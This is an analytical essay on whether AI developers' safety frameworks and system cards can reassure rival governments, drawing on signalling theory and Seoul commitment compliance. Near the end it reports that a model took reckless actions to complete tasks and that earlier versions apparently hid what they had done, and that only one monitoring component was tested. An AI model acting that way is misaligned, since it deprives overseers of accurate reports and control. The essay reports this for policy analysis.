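# Company transparency as a means of reassurance between states on artificial intelligence

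## What reassurance between states is, and why AI companies matter to it

Reassurance is an attempt by one state to convince another that it does not intend, or is not able, to threaten it. Governments have long pursued it through visits, inspections, hotlines and exchanges of military data. Artificial intelligence complicates this because private companies build most of the advanced systems. A government that wants to know how capable another country's AI is, and how carefully it is controlled, gets much of its information from documents those companies wrote. Whether such documents can reassure anyone depends first on why governments that do not want to fight each other still come to fear each other.

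### Why states misread each other

No authority stands above states to enforce their promises, so each looks after its own safety. This creates what the political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), calls the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also raid coasts and cut off trade. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, saw only the threat from Germany's navy. He argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct, because the German navy was a weapon against Britain, but Britain could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

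Jervis explains the logic with the Stag Hunt, a parable from Rousseau. Two hunters will catch a stag if both hold their posts, and each prefers this outcome to any other. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit gets a smaller meal and leaves his partner with nothing. Jervis only ranks the outcomes, but illustrative numbers show how fear can prevent cooperation. Suppose sharing the stag is worth 4 to each hunter, catching a rabbit while the partner waits is worth 3, catching a rabbit when the partner does too is worth 2, and waiting alone is worth 1. If a hunter thinks his partner will stay with probability *p*, staying is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and leaving is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so he should stay only if *p* is above one half. If waiting alone instead means disaster, worth −8, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91%. The rewards for leaving have not changed and both hunters still prefer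 to share the stag, but each should now leave if he sees more than about a 9% chance that the other will.

Reassurance is an effort to raise *p* in the other side's mind. Jervis gives the example of Khrushchev's offer to withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba, in which he told Kennedy that the Soviet leaders knew they could not successfully attack the United States. Kennedy therefore had no reason to strike first. Jervis writes that inspection also helps because it relieves immediate worries and warns of later dangers, though even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that a peaceful state will stay peaceful. Splitting one large bargain into many small ones helps too, since each side can see whether the other keeps its word before risking more.

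States often cannot tell a rival's motives from its conduct alone. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, points out that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss. If conduct alone revealed motives, he argues, states would know when they were in a security dilemma and try to get out of it. Governments also tend to assume that their own good intentions are obvious. During the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation that felt threatened by the treaty was showing a guilty conscience. A government that reasons this way treats every foreign objection as evidence of aggression, and a government that takes the good intentions of its own AI companies for granted could easily do the same.

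The security dilemma does not explain everything. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, objected that it leaves the main puzzle untouched: war is costly, so some settlement should exist that both sides prefer to fighting, and if the trouble is only misunderstanding, the two sides could presumably talk. One of his answers is private information. Leaders know things about their own forces and resolve that others do not, and in a bargain they often gain by misrepresenting them. His other main answer is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because at least one side would later have an incentive to break it. Private information is the more damaging for anyone who hopes to reassure by publishing, because the receiver knows that a dishonest sender would publish something similar. (Hence the interest in costly signals, meaning statements that an insincere sender would find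 too expensive to make.)

Reassurance can also be the wrong policy. As Jervis notes, conciliation endangers the state that tries it if the other side is aggressive, and some regimes stay insecure whatever their neighbours do.

AI fits both accounts. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two mechanisms to a race for artificial superintelligence and claims that both, but especially the commitment problem, add to the risk of a pre-emptive war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that a rival might interpret rapid AI progress as a sign of imminent aggression. AI reveals less about a state's intentions than a troop build-up on a border does. A language model that summarises business documents can, with further training, summarise intelligence reports, so, as *New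 Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) observes, possession of the technology does not predict how its owner means to use it.

### Confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures are a standard, modest way for states to reduce mistrust or the risk of misreading each other, and they are usually voluntary. Under the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe, for example, governments exchanged data on troop movements. Under another arrangement from the Cold War, Washington and Moscow notify each other of missile launches through dedicated risk reduction centres. Shoker and colleagues note that the Russian military kept sending these notices during the invasion of Ukraine. That is about as good a record as such measures have. The incident channel for AI that the United States and China agreed to set up in September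 2026 is also a confidence-building measure.

The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) keeps a repository of these measures, and its *Military confidence building measures* sorts them under five headings: communication and coordination, observation and verification, military constraints, training and education, and cooperation and integration. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the most cited attempt to apply the idea to AI, uses four headings. It keeps communication, observation and cooperation, drops constraints and training, and adds transparency. The UN's constraints limit what armed forces do, for example by capping the number of large exercises. The AI list includes ways of informing, labelling, testing and rehearsing, but no limits on what anyone may build.

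Specialists disagree about how much agreement such measures need in advance. According to UNODA, a state can adopt one unilaterally, and the parties need not share an assessment of the security situation, only a desire to avoid escalation. Shoker and colleagues argue in their 2024 article that states will take part only if they interpret the risks in the same way. For AI, the stricter view is probably more accurate. Two hostile governments can agree on what a missile launch is even if they agree on nothing else, but they have no comparable agreement on which model capabilities or failures warrant a notice.

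### Where the facts about AI are

Older confidence-building measures assumed that the body sending the information was the body that had it. UNODA defines military confidence-building measures as procedures "involving national defence organizations". The ministry that plans an exercise can announce it, and the air force that fires a missile can give notice of the launch.

Frontier developers, the companies and laboratories that build the most capable general-purpose models, hold much of the relevant knowledge about AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats a contrast that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison drew in 2023. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while AI is driven by private companies that compete with each other for primacy and may undervalue the national interest. Shoker and colleagues warn that officials may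 struggle to give assurances to their foreign counterparts if they do not know what capabilities exist within their own borders. For example, a defence minister might sincerely but wrongly promise that the country has no model able to plan a serious cyberattack.

However, even if every developer were completely open, a foreign government would still have to guess about military use, which is often what worries it most. A developer knows what its model could do in tests, but only the armed forces know whether they have connected that model to a targeting system, and on what terms.

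Most of the information that becomes public comes from two kinds of company document. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that names dangerous capability levels and commits the developer to particular steps when a model reaches them. A system card is a document that a developer issues with a model to report its tested capabilities, risks and safeguards. Developers write both mainly for customers, regulators and other researchers. The receiving government is the foreign government that reads and judges these documents. The home state is the state where the developer is based and whose law it must obey. In the older pattern, the home state sent the information itself, but when a company publishes a document, its home state may not see it before a rival state does.

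UNIDIR (2023), the UN's institute for disarmament research, warned that traditional instruments for preventing incidents may not be adequate for the risks AI poses to international security. A year later, UNIDIR (2024) found that different actors frequently invoked confidence-building measures for AI in different policy forums. The idea has drawn enthusiasm, but there is less agreement on who should carry it out.

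### The 2023 workshop

The 2023 proceedings by Shoker, Reddie and colleagues are the fullest early attempt to give companies a role in reassurance between states. They came out of a workshop hosted by OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California, which brought together participants from AI laboratories, government, academia and civil society. Of the 23 named authors, ten worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Hugging Face, and most of the others worked at American universities and think tanks. None listed a Chinese institution, though some participants chose to remain anonymous. The authors say their claims do not represent their employers' views. The proceedings are therefore good evidence of what Western specialists thought companies could contribute, but they offer very little basis for judging what the Chinese government would believe.

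The participants settled on seven measures, which either laboratories or governments could put into practice. The proceedings are frank about the obstacles.

| Measure | What it would do | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Clarify who, or what system, caused an escalation | The other side may not answer |
| Incident sharing | Spread word of failures and near misses | No agreed definition of an incident; weak incentives to report |
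| Model, transparency and system cards | Describe a model's uses, limits and test results | Outsiders struggle to verify the contents |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Show which material a machine made | Attackers can remove or forge the marks |
| Collaborative red teaming (joint attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of a model) | Let the parties see capabilities for themselves | Joint work needs some trust to begin with |
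| Table-top exercises | Rehearse responses to a crisis | Hard to organise between distrustful states |
| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Give laboratories common safety tests | Export rules restrict some weapons-related information |

In February 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, the People's Liberation Army refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Some researchers attributed the refusal to a view within the Chinese military that transparency is a disadvantage and makes the other side's brazen behaviour look normal. If that reading is right, a government receiving a disclosure may regard the whole exercise as a trap, as well as doubting what it is told.

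System cards interested the participants because a card can tell outsiders what a model does and where it fails without giving them access to the model or the research details that would let them copy it. Military secrets can rarely be separated in this way. In a 2024 article, Shoker and colleagues argue that cards could also help in a crisis. If a military system built on a model misfires and the government responsible blames a malfunction, its rival may well suspect an excuse. The explanation may be more credible, and the risk of escalation lower, if the developer had disclosed the same flaw months earlier. The argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning rather than an actual case, and it requires that the card describe the flaw that causes the accident.

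The proceedings also suggest that states share their procedures for assuring safety, for instance by defining which capabilities require extra approval and naming who gives it. Companies' safety frameworks now do something similar.

The workshop's participants themselves cautioned that outsiders have difficulty verifying a card. Developers often keep the base model (the version that exists before the final rounds of safety training) to themselves and release a refined, usually safer version. The card, however, often describes the base model, so a third party that repeats the tests on the public version may get different results without learning whether the card was accurate. Shoker and colleagues consider this especially serious in international security, because adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or under-report their base models' capabilities. This is the problem Fearon described.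 A state gains by looking stronger if it wants to deter and by looking weaker if it wants to avoid provoking a response, so the receiving government does not know in which direction to correct for the error. The workshop proposed supporting cards with other activities, such as collaborative red teaming, but this requires access, and cards were attractive because they avoided that need.

### Three possible answers

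Company disclosure might replace measures between states. Showing this would require at least one case in which the government being reassured relaxed a restriction or lowered its estimate of a threat because of a company's document, without any supporting arrangement between governments.

Company disclosure also provides information that states need for their own reassurance measures. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China exchange the locations of major AI data centres and updates on internal AI capabilities, so that each can judge how close the other is to dangerous systems and both can prepare for later verification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* likewise sets out a path from voluntary transparency to verified limits. Governments would make these exchanges, but they would have to get much of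 the information from developers.

The remaining possibility is discounting, in which a government reads the disclosure but gives it less weight because it doubts the company. A government may discount some of a company's claims and not others. For example, a foreign ministry might well believe a company that admits to losing control of a model, but discount the same company's assurance that the next one is safe.

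## When a company's statement should change a foreign government's mind

A government that discounts a company's claim still has to decide by how much. Scholars of international relations usually begin by asking what the sender gave up or risked by making the claim. Statements that involve no sacrifice or risk are called cheap talk, and Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, give private diplomatic assurances as the standard example. They think such assurances still have some value, because officials who stress the same goals for years give a rival some noisy evidence of what they want. However, officials with worse goals can say the same things.

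Freelance work platforms show how a claim becomes less informative when anyone can make it. For years they let workers mark themselves, for free, as available for 30 or more hours a week. *Can costly signals fix hiring*, from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports that at first, workers who claimed high availability got more invitations and were more likely to sign contracts. Later, researchers found that 88.6% of workers had chosen the full-time label, however busy they were, and that these workers accepted invitations barely more often than the rest. An AI developer's statement that it takes safety seriously can become uninformative in the same way, because a careless developer has as much reason to make it as a careful one.

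### The separating condition

A costly signal lets a receiver tell sincere senders from insincere ones if insincere senders would lose more by sending it than they would gain by being believed, and sincere senders would lose less than they would gain.

Suppose a foreign government would lift its ban on a developer's products if it believed the developer was careful, and that this would be worth $1 billion to any developer, careful or careless. Inviting outside inspectors would cost a careful developer $50 million in staff time, but a careless one would also have to spend $1.5 billion fixing the problems they found. Only the careful developer would gain by inviting them, so the government could conclude that a developer that did so was careful. If the inspection were so shallow that it cost either developer only $50 million, both would invite inspectors. If it exposed trade secrets worth $2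 billion, neither would. In both cases, the government could not tell which kind of developer it was dealing with.

A sacrifice by the sender therefore proves little on its own. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) points out that a convincing signal must be one that would hurt a dishonest sender, even if it does an honest one no harm. States trying to reassure each other rarely have such a signal available. A state that cuts its army to calm one neighbour is also weaker against every other neighbour, so honest states hesitate and send weaker signals, which dishonest states can copy. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) notes continuing disagreement over whether benign states can always find a signal that is convincing but not too risky to send. AI developers face a commercial version of this problem, because a company that delays a model may lose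 customers to rivals even if its reasons are sincere.

Bad news also has to be credible to change a foreign government's mind. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two competing laboratories, each with private evidence of danger, and argues that a warning from one will not lead to joint action if the other suspects it of exaggerating the risk. A Chinese ministry might suspect that an American company's general warning about AI was meant to slow Chinese laboratories down. An admission of the company's own failure is easier to believe, because it can drive away customers and bring in regulators.

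### Four ways to pay

James Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A sender can sink costs, by spending something it cannot recover, or tie its hands, by arranging to incur a penalty if it backs down. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) observed that these definitions depend on whether the sender incurs the cost now or later, and whether its later conduct changes that cost. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of signal, and Quek called the two that Fearon had not named installment costs and reducible costs.

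In October 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. The paper applies all four to AI.

| Type | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example from an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public pledge to pause development if safeguards fall behind |
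| Sunk costs | Now | No | Months of expert testing before a release |
| Installment costs | Later, often bit by bit | No | Revenue lost while a finished model stays off the market |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

Tying hands is the cheapest option for an honest company, which never expects to pay the penalty for breaking its pledge. What deters a dishonest company is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If breaking a pledge would earn a company $100 million and exposure would cost it $300 million, the pledge restrains it only if the chance of exposure is above one third. The company must also be unable to withdraw the pledge. In September 2023, Anthropic made a pledge to pause, which it removed in February 2026, according to Tech Trenches'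 *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

Someone must also want to impose the penalty. Yoder doubts that voters reliably punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival state, because publics tend to punish concessions more than toughness. Companies may face a more reliable penalty for breaking a safety pledge. American customers care little whether a developer keeps its promises to Beijing, but they do care whether its product is safe. They therefore have their own reasons to enforce the pledge, which the domestic audience for a foreign policy promise often lacks.

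Sunk costs are less effective as signals. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes the measurements, changes to the model and consultations with outside experts that went into preparing GPT-4 for release. Much of this work also makes a product easier to sell, so a company that cared only about revenue would have done a good deal of it anyway. Patell and Guest add a more basic objection. An insincere sender incurs the same sunk cost as a sincere one, so the signal separates them only if the sincere sender places more value on being trusted. They argue that the opposite holds for states on the way to overwhelming power, because the aggressive state has more to gain from being left alone.

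Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad, where building the base is a sunk cost and guarding and staffing it for decades is an installment cost. Quek also distinguishes installments that the sender must keep paying from those it can stop paying. Withholding a model is the second kind, because the company can release it at any time. A foreign government can count the revenue the company has already lost, but it has to guess whether the company will keep withholding the model.

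A reducible cost is one that the sender partly recovers if it does what it said it would. Quek's example is a state that builds bomb shelters, which cost money now but would reduce its losses in a war, making its threat to fight more believable. A signal meant to reassure has to reward restraint instead. The interpretable models that CSET suggests fit this loosely, because a careful developer can use them to find faults, but a careless one may also benefit from understanding its product better. A deposit that a company forfeits if it breaks its pledge would fit better. Patell and Guest count such escrow schemes for states among the more promising signals, though they admit that the idea is well outside normal policy.

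Quek tested the four types on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each read that one country had threatened another with war over a piece of territory, and that making the threat had cost the first country 0, 2 or 10 on a scale of ten. They then rated how likely that country was to carry out the threat. For sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs, a cost of 10 made the threat more believable than a cost of zero, but a cost of 2 did not. Reducible costs made it more believable at both levels.

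If this carried over to AI, small gestures by developers would mostly be wasted. But Quek tested threats, and reassurance is probably harder. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022), another survey experiment, found that Americans took a rival's aggressive acts as proof of deep hostility but doubted its conciliatory ones. Neither experiment tested how officials judge a company's document.

### How far belief should move

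Bayes' rule turns the separating condition into a number. Suppose a foreign government thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a developer is restrained, in the sense that it would hold back a dangerous model even at a loss. Suppose also that restrained developers publish a system card with probability 0.9 and unrestrained ones with probability 0.8. If the developer publishes a card, the government's belief that it is restrained should become

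(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53.

Now suppose that restrained developers delay a profitable release with probability 0.6 and unrestrained ones with probability 0.1. After a delay the belief should become

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 0.86.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. In this example, restrained developers publish cards more often than they delay releases, but a delay is far better evidence of restraint because it is six times as likely from a restrained developer as from an unrestrained one. For a card, the ratio is only 9 to 8.

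On the same figures, a missing card should change a foreign government's belief more than a published one. A restrained developer fails to publish with probability 0.1 and an unrestrained one with probability 0.2, so a missing card lowers the belief that the developer is restrained from 0.5 to about 0.33. If nearly every developer publishes a card, publishing one provides little reassurance, though failing to publish is still a bad sign.

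A hostile government would start lower. From a prior of 0.1, the card moves it to about 0.11 and the delay to 0.4, which still leaves it thinking the developer is probably unrestrained. Nor does a change of belief always justify a change of policy: 0.86 clears the 50% threshold in the earlier Stag Hunt example, but not the 91% one that applies when misplaced trust means disaster. (This also assumes that the government can treat a company's restraint as its home state's, which is a large assumption.)

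### The GPT-4 card and the delayed Claude

*Decoding Intentions*, a CSET paper, compares two signals of this kind from 2023. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March. Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. According to the paper, the system card was well received by researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks, but did less to convince people of OpenAI's general commitment to safety.

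*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that the safety report OpenAI published with GPT-4 lost much of its force as a signal because of the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, an older model that OpenAI's customers already used, which is presumably why the company saw no need for similar testing and publication. The launch alarmed competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster. OpenAI had not meant the launch as a signal, but it helped to start the kind of race that the company had said it wanted to avoid, in which companies cut corners.

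The paper gave more weight to Anthropic's delay because the company gave up possible revenue. It classed this as an installment cost and interpreted it as an effort to promote careful norms in the industry. In Ars Technica, Orland (2023) highlighted the paper's praise for Anthropic's choice not to turn its technology into a product.

The paper's ranking seems right, but a foreign government should be slower than the paper to infer a motive from Anthropic's delay. It would want to know whether Anthropic could have launched earlier at a profit, since a company short of staff or computing power might also have waited. It would also face what Yoder calls ambiguity about the issue that motivates a signal. A company may delay a chatbot because it dislikes commercial racing and still be willing to sell the same model to its country's armed forces, so the delay is hardly any evidence about military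 use.

The comparison caused trouble at OpenAI because Toner sat on its board. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reprimanded her in an email and said the paper put the company at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, who returned four and a half days later. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* cites a New Yorker report that he had tried to set directors against each other to force Toner out.

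Accounts differ on how much the paper contributed to Altman's dismissal. Toner, quoted in Fortune (2024), said that things came to a head after it appeared, but that the directors dismissed Altman because, over several years, they had stopped believing what he told them. The writer Gwern, in a comment reproduced by Willison (2023), called the paper a pretext for gaining control of the board. Still, if the email was reported accurately, Altman thought that a few pages about OpenAI's credibility could hurt the company with a regulator. In that case, a reputation for safety is worth a good deal to a developer, and by the separating condition a convincing signal must require a larger sacrifice.

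Anthropic sent a similar signal on a larger scale in 2026. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how, on April 7, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but gave only selected partners access to the model, because it judged the model too skilled at cyberattacks for a broad release. *Against credulous AI hype* disagrees with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, whom it quotes calling this "quite a costly" decision because Anthropic's annualised revenue had just risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months and Mythos stood to earn even more. TPI Media Group reported the opposite suspicion, that awe at the model was good for Anthropic's business and for a rumoured stock market listing.

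Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first model of that tier for the general public. According to *Anthropic accused of ‘secret sabotage’ as Claude Fable 5 silently limits capabilities* (Goldman, 2026), the company had confidentially filed for a listing just over a week earlier. Even if an immediate release would have at once doubled Anthropic's revenue from a rate of $30 billion a year, the nine-week delay would have cost it about $5 billion, and the real loss was probably much smaller.

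How much a foreign government should learn from the delay depends on how likely it thinks an unrestrained company would be to do the same for publicity. If it puts that probability at 0.5 instead of 0.1 and keeps the other figures in the worked example, the delay raises its belief from 0.5 to only about 0.55. More generally, the 2023 report *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* holds that a signal works only if its audience takes it to mean what the sender intends. CSET likewise warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments. Anthropic knows roughly what the delay cost it, but a ministry in Beijing has to estimate this from outside and has every reason to estimate low.

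### When the stakes or the sender change

Patell and Guest consider a hard case, in which the United States might acquire AI powerful enough to threaten the survival of other states. They argue that this prospect worsens two problems. In the power shift problem, the sacrifice a signal requires today may be trivial next to what the sender could gain once it is much stronger, so an aggressive state would make the sacrifice, wait, and then do as it liked. In the type shift problem, the sender's intentions change. Standard models of signalling assume that a sender is either restrained or aggressive and stays that way, but governments change leaders, and leaders change their minds, perhaps most of all when they acquire unprecedented power.

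The power shift problem applies only partly to companies. A state that dominated the world might no longer care what other states thought of it, but even the largest company still needs customers, chips and electricity, and its home state can fine it or break it up. The threat of future punishment therefore lasts longer for a company. A company also has less to gain, mostly money and market position.

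A developer might still delay for the money alone. Suppose a delay costs it $2 billion, and the trust it earns gives it a 10% chance of capturing a market worth $100 billion. The expected gain is $10 billion, so even an insincere developer would delay. As Patell and Guest note, sums that look very large today could look trivial if powerful AI brings massive economic growth, and several American developers openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. So the more firmly a company believes its own forecasts, the less its present sacrifices show that it is sincere.

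Patell and Guest leave open the possibility that reassurance could work. A rival is unlikely to be certain that American AI will bring dominance, or that Washington would abuse it, and the United States may only need to keep that rival's fear below the level at which it would attack. By the same reasoning, companies have a better chance of influencing small decisions. A delayed release might reasonably persuade a foreign government to accept a technical meeting, even if it could never persuade it to stop preparing for the worst.

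Almost all of the type shift problem applies to companies too, and it may well be worse for them. A foreign ministry that had spent 2023 studying OpenAI's leaders would have seen the board remove the chief executive, who returned within a week, after which Toner and other directors left. Anthropic had held Claude back to avoid feeding a race, but in March 2024 it launched Claude 3 and claimed that the model outperformed its peers. The company's intentions may have changed, or outsiders may have read too much into the delay. A foreign government could not easily have told which, and either way it would have been wrong about Anthropic's future conduct.

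Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that outsiders need confidence that a developer is not planning harm now, and that any change of plan would show early enough for them to act. Installment costs have a modest advantage on the first point. Each month that a company keeps paying is fresh evidence of its current intentions, whereas money it spent on testing two years ago is evidence about the people who were in charge then. But a government watching a withheld model may get no notice until the company releases it, which would be too late to act.

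## What safety frameworks and system cards show a foreign government

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced voluntary commitments by sixteen AI companies. These Seoul commitments are still the closest thing to a common rule on what developers disclose publicly, although California and the European Union have since made some of the same disclosures compulsory. A foreign government can use the commitments as a checklist when it reads a safety framework or system card.

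### What the companies promised in Seoul

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists the signatories. Nine of the original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral of France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and Zhipu of China. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them, although the organisers had approached others, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Magic and Nvidia from the United States and MiniMax and 01.AI from China joined later.

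Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework should set thresholds, the levels of risk that the company would find intolerable without adequate measures against them, and explain how the company chose them. If no measures can keep a model's risks below the thresholds, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. The company itself judges whether it has reached that point, because companies may continue "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds".

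The provisions on disclosure to governments favour the home state. Companies promise to report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the more sensitive details with "trusted actors", but the only governments the text names among these are home governments. A ministry in Beijing that reads OpenAI's framework therefore knows that a fuller account may exist and that, if so, the US government is the one most likely to have seen it. The State Department would be in the same position if Zhipu published a framework.

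The thresholds are also hard to compare. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* reports that 27 countries and the EU agreed at the summit to develop shared thresholds, but China did not join them. Meanwhile, companies set their own. OpenAI's "High" level for biology applies when a model gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats. Google DeepMind's first level for biological weapons applies when a model adds expected harm "at severe scale" in the hands of actors with low to medium resources. A ministry that knew only that two models had each crossed a threshold could not tell which was more dangerous.

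### Who has kept the promises

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, made the most recent full count of company safety frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that companies had published by December 2025.

| Element | Signatories that had published it | Companies whose frameworks lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | 12 of 20 | |
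| Capability thresholds | 9 of 20 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 20 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 20 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |

Fewer than half of the signatories had published the thresholds on which the whole scheme depends. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. An earlier copy of the list, from a month after the Paris deadline, has the same six names plus Nvidia, so Nvidia was the only one of those seven companies to publish a framework in the rest of the year.

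The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to June 3, is more recent but covers fewer companies. It grades nine developers, seven of which had signed the promise to publish a safety framework. Of those seven, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published one. Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) had not, sixteen months after the deadline. In Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral said the index penalises open-source developers, whose customers can build in their own controls. That may be a fair complaint about the grades, but Mistral did promise to publish a framework.

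The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added companies to the list of signatories on February 7, 2025, days before the Paris summit opened. The Future of Life Institute's index came out after the New Delhi summit of February 2026, but the Seoul text is still the only pledge from these summits that it counts. The index also tracks a questionnaire that the G7 launched in February 2025. The questionnaire is in some ways more useful to a foreign ministry, because every company answers the same questions and the OECD publishes the answers in full. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have filed substantive answers, while Meta, xAI and Mistral have filed none. The index notes that the three Chinese companies it grades are not based in a G7 country, so the most comparable set of disclosures leaves out China, whose developers Washington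 most wants to understand.

A published framework may also commit a company to very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of every rival would have scored 54%. The researchers acknowledge that these standards are harsh for a young field, and they scored what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do.

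Its findings on wording matter more to a foreign reader than the scores. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. An insincere company can make such a pledge at little risk, because outsiders cannot tell what would count as a breach.

The promise to share details with governments is hard to audit, and the early record was poor. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of four developers had not yet given the UK's AI institute the pre-release access they had agreed to in 2023. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any external body when a model crosses a danger threshold. Google DeepMind "aims" to share relevant information with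 appropriate authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Anthropic's procedures follow the deadlines in Californian and EU law, so the EU is a partial exception among foreign governments.

### What a ministry learns from a card

One of the most recent system cards, which Anthropic issued in September 2026, covers two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A foreign ministry learns from it that these models have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any Anthropic has released, and that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model, on almost all the card's cyber evaluations. The ministry also learns that METR tested the models too, with findings that Anthropic describes as consistent with its own. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their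 developers did not intend, as "low", up from "very low".

This last item is the most informative. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations. The admission is fairly believable because it goes against the company's own interest. But the ministry still cannot turn "low" into a number, so it knows that Anthropic's estimate rose but not from what level or to what level. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because the thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

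The card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026, is longer and in places more candid. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a forum post, quotes a passage in which Anthropic describes unprecedented reliability but admits that, when the model fails, it sometimes takes actions the company finds "quite concerning". These generally involved reckless measures to complete a difficult task, and in rare cases earlier versions of the model seemed to hide what they had done.

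The corrections are also worth reading. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that, the day after publication, the company removed a quotation attributed to Mythos that came from an older model, and corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside research group. Anthropic made a more serious correction to a companion report, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), three days after publication, clarifying that its testers had attacked only one key component of the system that monitors the model, not the whole system. A ministry that had translated the first version could have thought the safeguard better tested than it was, though publishing the correction counts in the company's favour.

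Some developers also publish a specification of how they want a model to behave. An outsider can compare this with the model's behaviour in tests to tell a fault from a design choice. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed specifications. If a foreign government saw worrying behaviour in a model from one of the other seven, it would have to guess whether the developer had intended it.

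### What stays out of sight

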